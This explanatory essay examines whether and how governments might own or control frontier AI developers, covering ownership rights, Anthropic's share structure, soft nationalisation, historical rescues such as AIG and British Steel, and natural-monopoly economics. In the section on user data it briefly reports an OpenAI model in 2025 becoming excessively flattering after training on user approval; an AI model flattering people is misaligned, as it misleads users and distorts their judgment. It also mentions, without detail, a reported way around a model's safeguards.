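# Public ownership and control of AI: one company, the whole industry, or public ownership in general

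## What do public ownership and public control mean?

Public ownership means that the state or a public body holds all or part of a company's shares or assets. Governments have used it for railways, water supply, banks and oil fields. Politicians and policy analysts now discuss it for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer is a company or public body that trains such systems. In late 2026, nearly all the leading developers are privately owned.

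A state has public control of a company when it can decide or veto what the company does, whether or not it owns any of it. Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or industry into state ownership, usually gives the state both ownership and control, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing in argument.

The word "public" is also confusing because it appears in the names of two kinds of company, and neither name means that the state owns shares or has a say in decisions. A public company on the stock market is one whose shares anyone can buy, and private investors usually own all of it. A public benefit corporation is also a private company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Delaware law requires it to balance its investors' interests against a wider good.

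### The rights inside ownership

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) defines property as rules governing access to and control of things of value. Ownership under such rules is a bundle of rights. Its "standard incidents", according to the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, quoted in *Ownership and Possession*, include the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it, take its income and dispose of its capital value.

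For a company, four rights matter most: taking the income (dividends and any rise in the share price), voting on questions that go to shareholders, appointing the people in charge, and selling. A shopkeeper who owns her shop outright has all four. In a large company they can sit with different people, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separated them unusually far. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe five classes of share:

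| Class | Intended holder | Income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no other vote |
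| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Limited matters only |
| N | Strategic business partners | Yes | Generally none |

The single Class F share carries votes but no income. The founders also hold Class A shares, which come to about 10% of the company according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), yet they have just over half of the ordinary votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% whenever the company issues new stock. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot cast the Class F votes alone. The arrangement can lapse, for instance if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days and a further 450 days then pass.

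The Class T share carries the power to appoint directors and almost no other rights. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, but it can replace the directors who can. Class N shares carry a right to income but no general vote. A company can also sell a claim on its income without issuing shares. For example, HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is under contract to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion.

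The right to sell can also be separated from the other rights. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares, most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365 days, with some exceptions. They kept their income and votes during that time. Conversely, a bank that takes shares as security for a loan can have the right to sell them if the borrower defaults, while the borrower collects the dividends and votes until then.

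A government that bought every Class A share in Anthropic, for more than a trillion dollars, could still lose an ordinary vote to the founders. The holder of the single Class T share would choose most of the board but receive no profit.

### Who develops frontier AI, and who owns the developers

Anthropic is both a public benefit corporation and a listed company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17. At that closing price, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The $81.3 billion it raised was a record for a stock market debut. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. The trust elects four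 of the company's seven directors.

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation that is not listed on a stock exchange, though The Paypers expects a listing as early as 2027. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company reorganised in October 2025, before later funding rounds, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft had slightly more equity than the Foundation, but the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update* says that the Foundation can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds, whatever the size of its stake, but that it is not the only party that can dismiss directors.

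Several developers are parts of much larger groups. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and Meta trains its own models. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and also presented seven in-house models in 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose June 2026 listing concentrated power with Musk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. The press called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to go public, but that is true only of companies whose main business is AI. A state that wanted a developer inside one of these groups would have to buy the whole group or split off the AI division, along with the data centres and staff it shares with the rest of the group.

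The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's AI developers, such as DeepSeek, as mostly private and quasi-private firms. The Chinese state has less need to own them because it steers them through model registration, procurement, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies. Many of their systems are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. Even complete ownership of a developer would not give a government control over copies already downloaded.

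### From reporting duties to nationalisation

States have many ways to influence a company, and outright purchase is the last of them. In rough order of how much the state takes on:

- A reporting duty obliges the developer to tell the state about, say, a large training run or a security breach, and leaves it free to proceed.
- Inspection lets officials look for themselves, as the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power stations.
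- A licence makes an activity unlawful without permission, which the state can refuse or withdraw.
- A veto leaves the company free except on particular decisions, such as exporting a sensitive technology, that the state may block.
- A golden share writes a veto over named decisions into the company's own constitution, whatever the share is worth.
- A minority stake, like the one Washington holds in the chipmaker Intel, entitles the state to part of the income and usually to some votes.
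- A majority stake normally lets the state choose the board while private investors keep the rest.
- Full nationalisation leaves the state as sole owner, with or without compensation for the old ones.

A state can hold its stake directly or through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds investments on the public's behalf. The proposals for public shares in AI companies mostly concern stakes like these. With a public option, the state instead runs its own service in competition with private ones, without changing who owns them.

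The order is not a reliable guide to how much control the state has. A regulator that can withdraw a developer's licence to train models has far more control over it than a treasury with a tenth of the shares and no votes. Full ownership adds control over decisions that nobody foresaw. The economist Oliver Hart and his co-authors developed a theory that ownership matters because it settles who decides whatever a contract doesn't cover. For example, a state with a veto over exports can stop an export, but the owner makes all the decisions that no one thought to write down.

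In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis called much of this range "soft nationalisation". It was forecasting US policy and said it was not recommending it. The group argued that private American companies led frontier AI and that their systems would become important for cyberattack and weapons. Because Washington treats technological superiority as a priority, the group expected it to increase its control over the companies step by step. Convergence listed thirteen sets of measures, including government liaisons inside the companies, security clearances for researchers, limits on customers and on computing power, and golden shares. It expected governments to combine them as circumstances required.

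It thought a full takeover was unlikely because American officials tend to believe that competition keeps the country ahead, several of the parent companies were each worth more than $1 trillion and used AI throughout the rest of their business, and lighter measures would probably be enough. This reasoning rests on a distinction between owning frontier AI and controlling it. The government wants particular kinds of control, chiefly over cyber capabilities, weapons development and China's access to the technology, and it can have those while shareholders keep the companies and run the commercial side. It is therefore hard to see what buying the companies would add that would justify the legal and political trouble.

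One of two objections from early readers was that the term was too broad, because almost every American industry is subject to government contracts and oversight, and nobody thinks of them all as half-nationalised. Convergence largely agreed. The term is more useful if it means growing state control over private companies, short of full ownership, through contracts, access rules, stakes and vetoes. Under this definition, a reporting duty alone does not count.

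The other objection was that the obstacles to a takeover look large only while the government regards AI as an ordinary technology. A government badly frightened of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would find a way to deal with the lawsuits and the compensation. This seems right, and Convergence never ruled out a takeover. It replied that politicians would take some years to become that worried and would try the softer measures first.

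So far the softer measures have come first. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme for early access to new models. It also directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because of a reported way around its safeguards. It held no stake in the scheme's participants that would have given it this power. The Cairo Review's essay on these events concludes that soft nationalisation is "already underway" and that the dispute is now about authority over releases. The facts of the Fable 5 case and the question of who had the authority to act remain contested, but a state can clearly delay a product without owning a share in its maker.

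### One company, an industry, or ownership itself

Reasons for public ownership can concern one company, a whole industry, or ownership in general. Some rest on a fact about one company, such as fraud or imminent bankruptcy. Others rest on a feature of an industry. The industry may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could. It may also produce large externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. Still other reasons are claims about ownership as a general principle. For example, the British Labour Party's Clause IV, which Sidney Webb drafted and the party adopted in 1918, committed it to common ownership of the means of production, regardless of which firms ran them.

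One test that helps tell these apart is whether the reason would still hold if a rival took this company's place, or if the company had new owners.

Suppose a town council proposes to buy the private company that supplies the town's water. One councillor supports the purchase because, she says, the company's managers falsified safety tests. Her reason would no longer apply if an honest rival ran the same pipes, or if new owners bought the company and dismissed the managers. Her argument is only against this company, and prosecuting the managers might address it more cheaply than buying the waterworks.

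Her neighbour on the council points out that the town has one network of pipes and nobody will ever lay a second, so residents must pay what the company asks. Any new owner, whether a rival company or the council, would have the same power over prices, although the council's managers would answer to voters. This reason concerns the whole industry because it applies to every water company whose customers have no other supplier. It doesn't settle whether the remedy should be public ownership or a cap on prices.

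A third member holds that the profit from something everyone needs should go to everyone. Changing the company or its private owner would not achieve this, because only public ownership gives the profit to everyone. His argument applies to other necessities as well as water, including bread and housing, so he should say whether he wants those to be publicly owned too.

The swap has to be complete. Suppose the worry is that the company employs half the town and would ruin it by collapsing. A small competitor that won a few of its customers would not pose the same risk, but one that took over the whole business would. The worry therefore applies to any company in that position, and a law can describe the position without naming a company. In AI policy, a firm-based rule does this using facts about a company, such as its revenue, spending or record. A model-based rule uses facts about an AI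 system, such as the computing power used to train it or its measured capabilities.

The claim that "Anthropic is too powerful to stay private" could be about one company, the whole industry, or public ownership in general. The speaker may distrust the seven people who vote the Class F share, in which case different founders would resolve the objection. If the speaker is worried about what the models can do, the same argument applies to OpenAI and Google once their models are as capable. And someone who thinks no private person should hold such power would object to any private shareholders, however well they behaved.

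## Do the reasons for taking over a single company fit an AI developer?

Governments have bought single companies without wanting to own the whole industry, usually in an emergency. Some wanted to rescue a firm whose collapse would hurt people outside it. Others wanted to protect the supply of something the country needed, such as steel or computer chips.

### Rolls-Royce, AIG and General Motors

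Rolls-Royce, the British maker of aircraft engines, went into receivership on 4 February 1971. It had promised the American manufacturer Lockheed a new engine at a fixed price, and the cost of developing it had risen to about £170 million, far above the original estimate. Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to office saying it would not prop up failing companies, but it bought the engine business from the receiver because the Royal Air Force and many airlines used Rolls-Royce engines and needed the company for spare parts. The car business went to private investors. Lockheed agreed to pay more for the engine, and the US Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to keep Lockheed in business. The British state sold the engine company on the stock market in 1987 for about £1.36 billion.

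American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage debt. When that debt lost value in 2008, the banks could demand cash that AIG didn't have. Officials feared that AIG's failure would bring down the banks it owed money to, although other insurers could have written its ordinary policies. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in return. The total commitment later reached about $182 billion. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, and the government reported an overall gain of about $22.7 billion.

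General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, when no private lender would finance a company of that size while it reorganised. The US government provided the money, and within six weeks a new company had bought the useful assets out of bankruptcy. The US government held 60.8% of the new company, a union health trust 17.5%, the governments of Canada and Ontario 11.7% and the old company's bondholders 10%. The old shareholders got nothing. The Treasury had put in about $49.5 billion and had lost more than $10 billion of it by the time it sold its last shares in December 2013. Defenders of the rescue weigh that loss against the jobs saved at GM and its suppliers.

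### British Steel, Intel and US Steel

The British state created British Steel in 1967 and privatised it in 1988, and the company became insolvent in 2019. The Chinese group Jingye bought it in 2020 for £70 million and promised to invest £1.2 billion, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. By March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. It turned down £500 million of public money towards cleaner furnaces and announced plans to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country.

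On 28 March, government officials advised ministers against a rescue. They said there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and suggested helping the local area cope with the job losses (National Audit Office, *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site*, 2026). Three days later, they learned of cancelled and diverted orders for raw materials. A blast furnace that runs out of materials and cools is costly and complicated to restart, so the government had little time to act. British Steel also supplied 80% of the steel needed by Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway tracks. An official estimate was that 10,000 jobs could be lost if the site closed.

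On Saturday 12 April, Parliament passed an emergency Act that let ministers give the company orders. Officials moved into the plant and barred Jingye's representatives from it, although Jingye still held every share. This kept the furnaces going, but the state was now paying the bills of a business it didn't own and couldn't sell. Ministers wanted a private partner to invest alongside them and could not reach terms with Jingye.

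A second Act in July 2026 allowed ministers to transfer the shares or property of steel companies into public ownership (Coates, *British Steel brought under public ownership*). They took over British Steel on 16 July. A minister told the House of Commons that an independent valuer would assess the compensation and that it "could be nil" (Hansard, *British Steel*, 2026). Jingye has demanded payment.

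State ownership has not made British Steel profitable. Public funding had reached £555 million by 18 June 2026 and was continuing at £1.3 million a day, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt*. The committee of MPs found no credible plan to make the business profitable. SteelOrbis reports that, since the takeover, British Steel has bought the Scunthorpe assets of Liberty Merchant Bar, a steel-bar maker that suspended work in 2024.

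Intel was in less trouble, because it was still solvent despite heavy losses. In August 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, using grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid. Officials wanted an American company to keep making advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It also got an option to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's holding in its own chip-making business falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling its factories. Within a year the stake was worth about $50 billion, according to a Reuters column. That is an excellent return, but it is little guide to whether the stake made the supply of chips safer.

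US Steel was not failing either. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, wanted to buy it for about $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and in June 2025 President Trump allowed it in exchange for promises of investment and a golden share. The share pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cutting the promised investment or closing plants early. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after officials objected.

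### What the cases share

| Company | Its situation | What the government could not replace in time | Private alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce | Insolvent | Engines and spare parts for aircraft already in service | No buyer ready to take on the new engine's costs |
| AIG | Out of cash | Payments due to banks | An attempt at a private loan failed |
| General Motors | Bankrupt | Jobs and orders for suppliers during a recession | No lender |
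| British Steel | Heavy losses, Chinese owner | The last two blast furnaces | No deal that ministers thought good value |
| Intel | Heavy losses, but solvent | Advanced chip-making by an American company | Private investors still willing to buy shares |
| US Steel | About to pass to a Japanese owner | Steelmaking under American control | A willing buyer, which one president rejected and the next accepted |

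In the clearest cases, the firm was near failure or foreign-owned, nobody could replace what it supplied in time, and no acceptable private buyer came forward. Rolls-Royce, AIG, General Motors and British Steel meet all three conditions, and the state ended up with all or most of each. Intel and US Steel meet them only loosely, and the US government took only a minority stake in Intel and a veto at US Steel. This rough pattern suggests that a full purchase makes sense only when all three conditions hold.

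The conditions also depend more on a company's position than on its character. Heath's ministers would have bought any insolvent firm that made the Royal Air Force's engines. For AI, the question is whether any developer is in a similar position or could soon be.

### Schneier and Sanders's plan for national laboratories

In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two developers, but only if they fail financially. Schneier and Sanders thought this quite possible. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform much alike, which keeps prices down. Chinese and open-source competitors are a few months behind and give similar models away.

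If the companies collapsed, Schneier and Sanders would split each in two. The research and product teams would become something like the American national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Executives and investors would not get generous payouts, and salaries would be in line with civil service pay. They argue that the public would get open models that carry no advertising, are trained only on properly licensed data and are designed to be useful rather than to replace people.

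These arguments are hard to combine, because the facts that would make the companies fail would also make them easy to replace. If the best models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only months behind, people who lost Claude or ChatGPT could switch to another model. Schneier and Sanders point out that use is growing so fast that many people would be disappointed if the companies vanished. This is surely true, but it shows that people want capable AI, which they could get from Google.

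Their deeper reason is that private, for-profit companies may be the wrong bodies to develop AI at all. That reason would apply to Meta today and to a rival that took Anthropic's place, so it is a claim about ownership in general. A financial collapse would make the purchase cheaper and easier to get through Congress, but it would not be the reason for it.

### Are the developers' finances weak?

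Three months after the essay, investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier. About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter.

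Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same nine months, but $94.3 billion of it involved no cash leaving the company. That part came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mostly notes that their holders can convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. The rest of the loss was nearly $10 billion. Even so, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, finds a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. The share sale added about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

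Anthropic's real weakness is how much it has promised to spend. A News puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure at about $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. Revenue from four quarters like the third would total $68 billion, and computing alone would use it all. Anthropic has roughly $210 billion in hand, which is enough to cover the coming year's payments three times over but is less than a quarter of the total. It can only meet the rest by growing a lot or raising more money.

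Anthropic's prospectus warns that slower growth could strain the company's cash and lead to defaults, because customers mostly pay for what they use while many of the costs are fixed (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, valued the shares at $92, above the sale price of $83, but told The National that the economics of the business remained very uncertain (*Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026).

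So investors have not rejected Anthropic, and it is unlikely to run out of money in the next year or so. A successful share sale doesn't show whether it could run out in 2029. Much less is public about OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares.

### What would happen if Anthropic became insolvent?

Suppose that in 2029 free models are good enough for most customers, Anthropic's revenue halves and nobody will lend to it. It files for bankruptcy protection, which stops creditors from seizing its assets while a court supervises a reorganisation or a sale.

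An AI developer's weights, the trained parameters of its models, are files. A bankruptcy court could approve their sale like that of any other asset, and a buyer with enough computing power could run them almost at once. But they would lose value quickly. A frontier model might be two generations out of date after a year in court, while a car factory would still be useful. A careless sale could also give the weights to a dangerous buyer. The US president can already block a foreign purchase that threatens national security, including one out of bankruptcy, so the government would not have to buy the weights to keep them from a foreign rival.

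The staff are harder to keep. No court can make researchers stay, and their shares would be worth little or nothing, so competitors would try to recruit them from the first day. A state purchase might speed up the departures. Schneier and Sanders say that employees unhappy with civil-service pay can go elsewhere, and the best of them probably would, since Google and Meta would still be hiring. Paying them more would be politically difficult. There was a public outcry when AIG, by then mostly state-owned, paid about $165 million in bonuses to keep staff in the division that had caused its losses.

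Anthropic's computing contracts would greatly affect the price of a rescue. The company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI deal alone comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Under American bankruptcy law, a company can usually keep the contracts it needs, if it pays what it has missed, and reject others. A supplier whose contract it rejects can claim damages as an unsecured creditor. A government could therefore leave most of the remaining commitments behind if it bought Anthropic's model weights and equipment out of bankruptcy, as Washington did with General Motors' assets. If it bought the shares before Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, the company would still owe all of those commitments.

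Customers would notice no change as long as someone paid for the computing. Computing bills of $70 billion are now due over twelve months, so three months would cost about $17.5 billion, and customers' payments would cover part of that. A public loan could pay the rest while the court looked for a buyer and customers tested alternatives. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and none accounts for more than 10%, so its failure would probably inconvenience many businesses without stopping any one industry.

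A private buyer seems likely too. Amazon and Google already supply Anthropic with data centres, own large stakes in it and develop competing models, and either could use Claude immediately. The prospect of a sale to a rival is also the best argument for a state purchase. If the only serious bidders were the largest rivals, a sale would leave fewer independent developers, and competition authorities might object. The buyer would also get the weights without the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power to appoint directors applies only to Anthropic. A government that wanted to preserve an independent competitor or its safety commitments could buy the assets, keep the teams together on decent pay and sell the business later, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. It would not need to do this to save the service, which would survive a private sale.

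### Is an AI developer too big to fail?

A company is "too big to fail" when its collapse would hurt so many others that a government feels obliged to save it. AIG was in this position because it owed cash to banks that owed cash to other banks. An AI developer that has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing could be in a similar position, since data-centre owners have planned their spending around its payments, and some have presumably borrowed against them.

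The likeness is only partial. The data-centre owners would lose income over several years, and they would still have buildings and chips to rent to someone else. If enough of them defaulted to endanger banks, the Federal Reserve could lend to the banks, which would cost less than running an AI company. Shareholders could lose more than a trillion dollars, but investors in technology shares lost around $5 trillion when the dot-com bubble burst after 2000, and the federal government didn't buy the companies.

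A promise of rescue also creates moral hazard, because people take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses. Several readers made similar complaints under the essay on Schneier's blog, and one wrote that if the companies failed, someone would buy the pieces. Schneier and Sanders have a partial answer, which is that shareholders and executives who expect to get nothing have little reason to gamble on a rescue. But lenders and suppliers take risks as well. The banks that had bought protection from AIG were paid in full when it was rescued, and a supplier that expected the same treatment would be willing to sign a larger contract with a financially weaker developer. The government could reduce this danger by saying in advance that it would only ever buy assets out of bankruptcy and would honour only the contracts it needed. Lenders and suppliers might not believe it, especially if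 it already owned shares. The Reuters column notes the view that a government stake itself makes a company too big to fail.

The case for a rescue is weak for most customers, then, because they could move to another model. Defence may be an exception. Suppose the US military had built Claude into the software its analysts use on classified networks. Replacing Claude would require security approval, testing and changes to every tool that relied on it. This could take months, which the military might not have during a war.

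That resembles the Royal Air Force's problem in 1971, but the air force couldn't copy an engine. A military can keep a copy of a model's weights and run the model on its own computers after the developer has gone. It could secure the right to do so in its contract and keep a second supplier's model approved and ready. Both measures would cost far less than buying the company. The copy would not come with the people who know how to correct its faults, so a government without these preparations might have to take over the team that served the military.

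When the American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, a Chinese-owned company bought most of the business and a separate American buyer took the military contracts. An AI developer would be harder to divide because its military and commercial products come from the same very expensive training runs. A small defence unit could maintain the old model but probably couldn't afford to train the next one. The military would need a rival's model within a year or two anyway.

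## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly or a public utility?

The case for rescuing a failing AI developer is weak because most of its customers could switch to another one. If only one developer were left, customers would have no alternative, and it could charge what it liked and turn away anyone it disliked, whoever owned it.

Governments have faced this problem in railways, electricity, gas and water. Some nationalised the whole industry. Others left the companies privately owned and regulated them as public utilities, which must serve everyone in their area at prices a regulator approves. Governments usually stepped in because a competitor would have had to build a second, very expensive network, and because customers had no other supplier and could not do without the service.

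### Britain's nationalised industries and America's utilities

Between 1946 and 1951, Clement Attlee's Labour government nationalised the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel. More than 500 councils and companies had supplied electricity, often at different voltages. Labour had promised in its 1945 manifesto that public ownership of gas and electricity would lower charges and prevent wasteful competition.

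Nationalising a whole industry has also sometimes been a remedy for too many firms, as it was with coal. Around 800 companies owned the mines, so nobody had a monopoly. A committee of mining engineers reported in 1945 that the mines were too small and had too many separate owners to modernise, and relations between miners and owners were bitter.

Conservative governments sold most of these industries in the 1980s and 1990s. In electricity, they separated the power stations, which could compete, from the wires, which were a natural monopoly, and a regulator limited what the wire companies could charge. This matters for AI because it shows that one part of an industry can be a natural monopoly while other parts are competitive.

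On the railways, one company, Railtrack, bought the tracks, and others ran the trains under temporary contracts. Railtrack became insolvent in 2001, and the tracks are now publicly owned again. Under the Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024, a public operator takes over each group of train services when the private contract ends, starting with South Western Railway in May 2025. Greater Anglia followed that October, although it was one of the most punctual operators in the country. Its record made no difference because the reasons for public ownership applied to every operator. Most passengers have no choice of train company on their line, and since the pandemic the government had been taking the fares and paying the companies a fee. The government could also wait for the contracts to end instead of buying shares, which it could not do with an AI developer.

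The United States more often regulated private owners. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the charges of Chicago's grain elevators, the warehouses that Midwestern grain passed through on its way east. Nine firms controlled the fourteen elevators and agreed on prices every year. An industry with a few suppliers, rather than just one, can therefore face utility rules if customers have no alternative to those suppliers.

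State commissions later regulated electricity, gas and telephones. They usually calculate what a company may collect from its customers like this:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

A gas company with $1 billion of pipes and an allowed return of 8% can collect $80 million a year on top of its costs. This formula stops the company from overcharging, but gives it a reason to lay more pipes than it needs, because each extra dollar of capital earns 8%. An AI developer under the same formula could raise its profits by buying more chips than it needs.

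### Would one developer be cheaper than two?

A natural monopoly is a matter of cost. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the standard definition:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, and q1 and q2 are the amounts two firms would produce. If the inequality holds however they divide the output, the market is a natural monopoly. Economists call such costs subadditive.

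Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering each query costs a fifth of a cent. A developer that answers q queries a year then has costs of $1 billion + $0.002 × q. If customers send a trillion queries, one developer spends $1 billion on training and $2 billion on answers, or $3 billion in total. Two developers that each answer half the queries spend $4 billion together, because each has to train its own model.

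| Queries a year | Cost with one developer | Cost with two | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | 83% |
| 1 trillion | $3 billion | $4 billion | 33% |
| 10 trillion | $21 billion | $22 billion | 5% |

The inequality holds in every row, so this is by definition a natural monopoly at any market size. But in the largest market, a second developer adds only 5% to the cost, and customers might gladly pay that to have a choice.

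Competition between the two may not last, though. If their models are identical, each will cut its price to win the other's customers until both charge a fifth of a cent, which covers the cost of producing answers but leaves nothing for training. Eventually one will leave the market, and the other can then raise its price.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to resemble a natural monopoly. Training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million, each further query was cheap, and newcomers would struggle to get enough chips and experienced researchers. They noted that a single producer would be most efficient if it couldn't overcharge. They concluded that governments might need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities.

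Goldstein and Salib reply that training, though expensive, costs little compared with the size of the market. They put the training of GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those rough figures, a duplicate training run would add about a sixth to the combined cost of training the model and answering users for a year.

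They also argue that high fixed costs don't always favour one firm. Once a ping-pong ball factory is at full capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first could. The example doesn't fit AI well, because a developer whose data centre is full can copy its model to another without retraining it, while a newcomer has to pay for training first. On the strict definition, frontier AI probably is a natural monopoly, so the title of their essay is too strong. Their better point is that the waste from duplicated training may be small compared with the benefits of competition.

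It is hard to say how small. A developer must also pay for research and failed experiments, and must soon train a replacement for each model. Anthropic's spending commitments cover both training and answering customers, so they don't show how much a competitor would have to duplicate. If the fixed part of the spending is growing faster than the market, the case for natural monopoly is getting stronger.

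### Variety, research and models that age in months

The cost comparison assumes that every firm sells the same thing. This is nearly true of water, but AI models differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or find that one writes better code and the other solves more maths problems. Goldstein and Salib point out that such customers may keep paying for both. Having several suppliers also limits the damage from a mistake. Vipra and Korinek warned that if much of the economy ran on versions of one model, that model's errors and security holes would appear everywhere at once.

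The comparison also assumes that everyone already knows how to make the product. In AI, experts disagree deeply about what will work next. Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. The second training run that looks like waste in the table above could be the one that uses a better method.

Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for their work on innovation. Companies innovate most when they have enough competition to push them and enough profit to make the effort worthwhile. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI, with about four firms at the front and many close behind, may be near that balance. They might be right, but nobody has measured how much competition would produce the most innovation in AI, and they could make much the same argument if there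 were three leading firms or six.

Their most persuasive argument is that being first protects an AI company for less time than it protects a railway. A railway lasts for decades, so the first company to build one can keep competitors out for just as long. But researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match today's $1 billion model for $125 million in two years.

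The Chinese developer DeepSeek is their main example. In late 2024 it reported training its V3 model, which was far better than the original GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the figure left out the cost of the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 left out research costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research behind it.

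Companies behind the frontier sell models comparable to those the leaders offered earlier. Such a model is probably good enough for a hospital that wants summaries of its notes. A bank looking for holes in its software before criminals find them will want the best model available, and may pay almost any price for it. Vipra and Korinek therefore treated these as two markets, and expected a few firms to dominate at the frontier and fierce competition behind it.

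A lead could also become permanent if it helped the leader to extend it. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania worried that user data would have this effect, because a popular model collects more conversations, improves by training on them and becomes more popular still. User data has turned out to matter less than he feared. Goldstein and Salib explain that developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, in settings that engineers build for the purpose. Training too heavily on users' approval can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering.

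AI that helps to develop AI is a more serious worry. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought that if models could improve themselves even a little, only companies that could invest even more would gain a lasting advantage. The leading company would use its best model, perhaps an unreleased one, to develop the next. Its followers might then fall further behind each year, however cheap last year's model became.

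### How concentrated are chips, cloud, models and applications?

The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* divides the AI supply chain into four layers: making chips, renting them out from data centres as cloud computing, using them to train models, and building applications on the models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration within several of these layers, and across them because the same companies operate in more than one.

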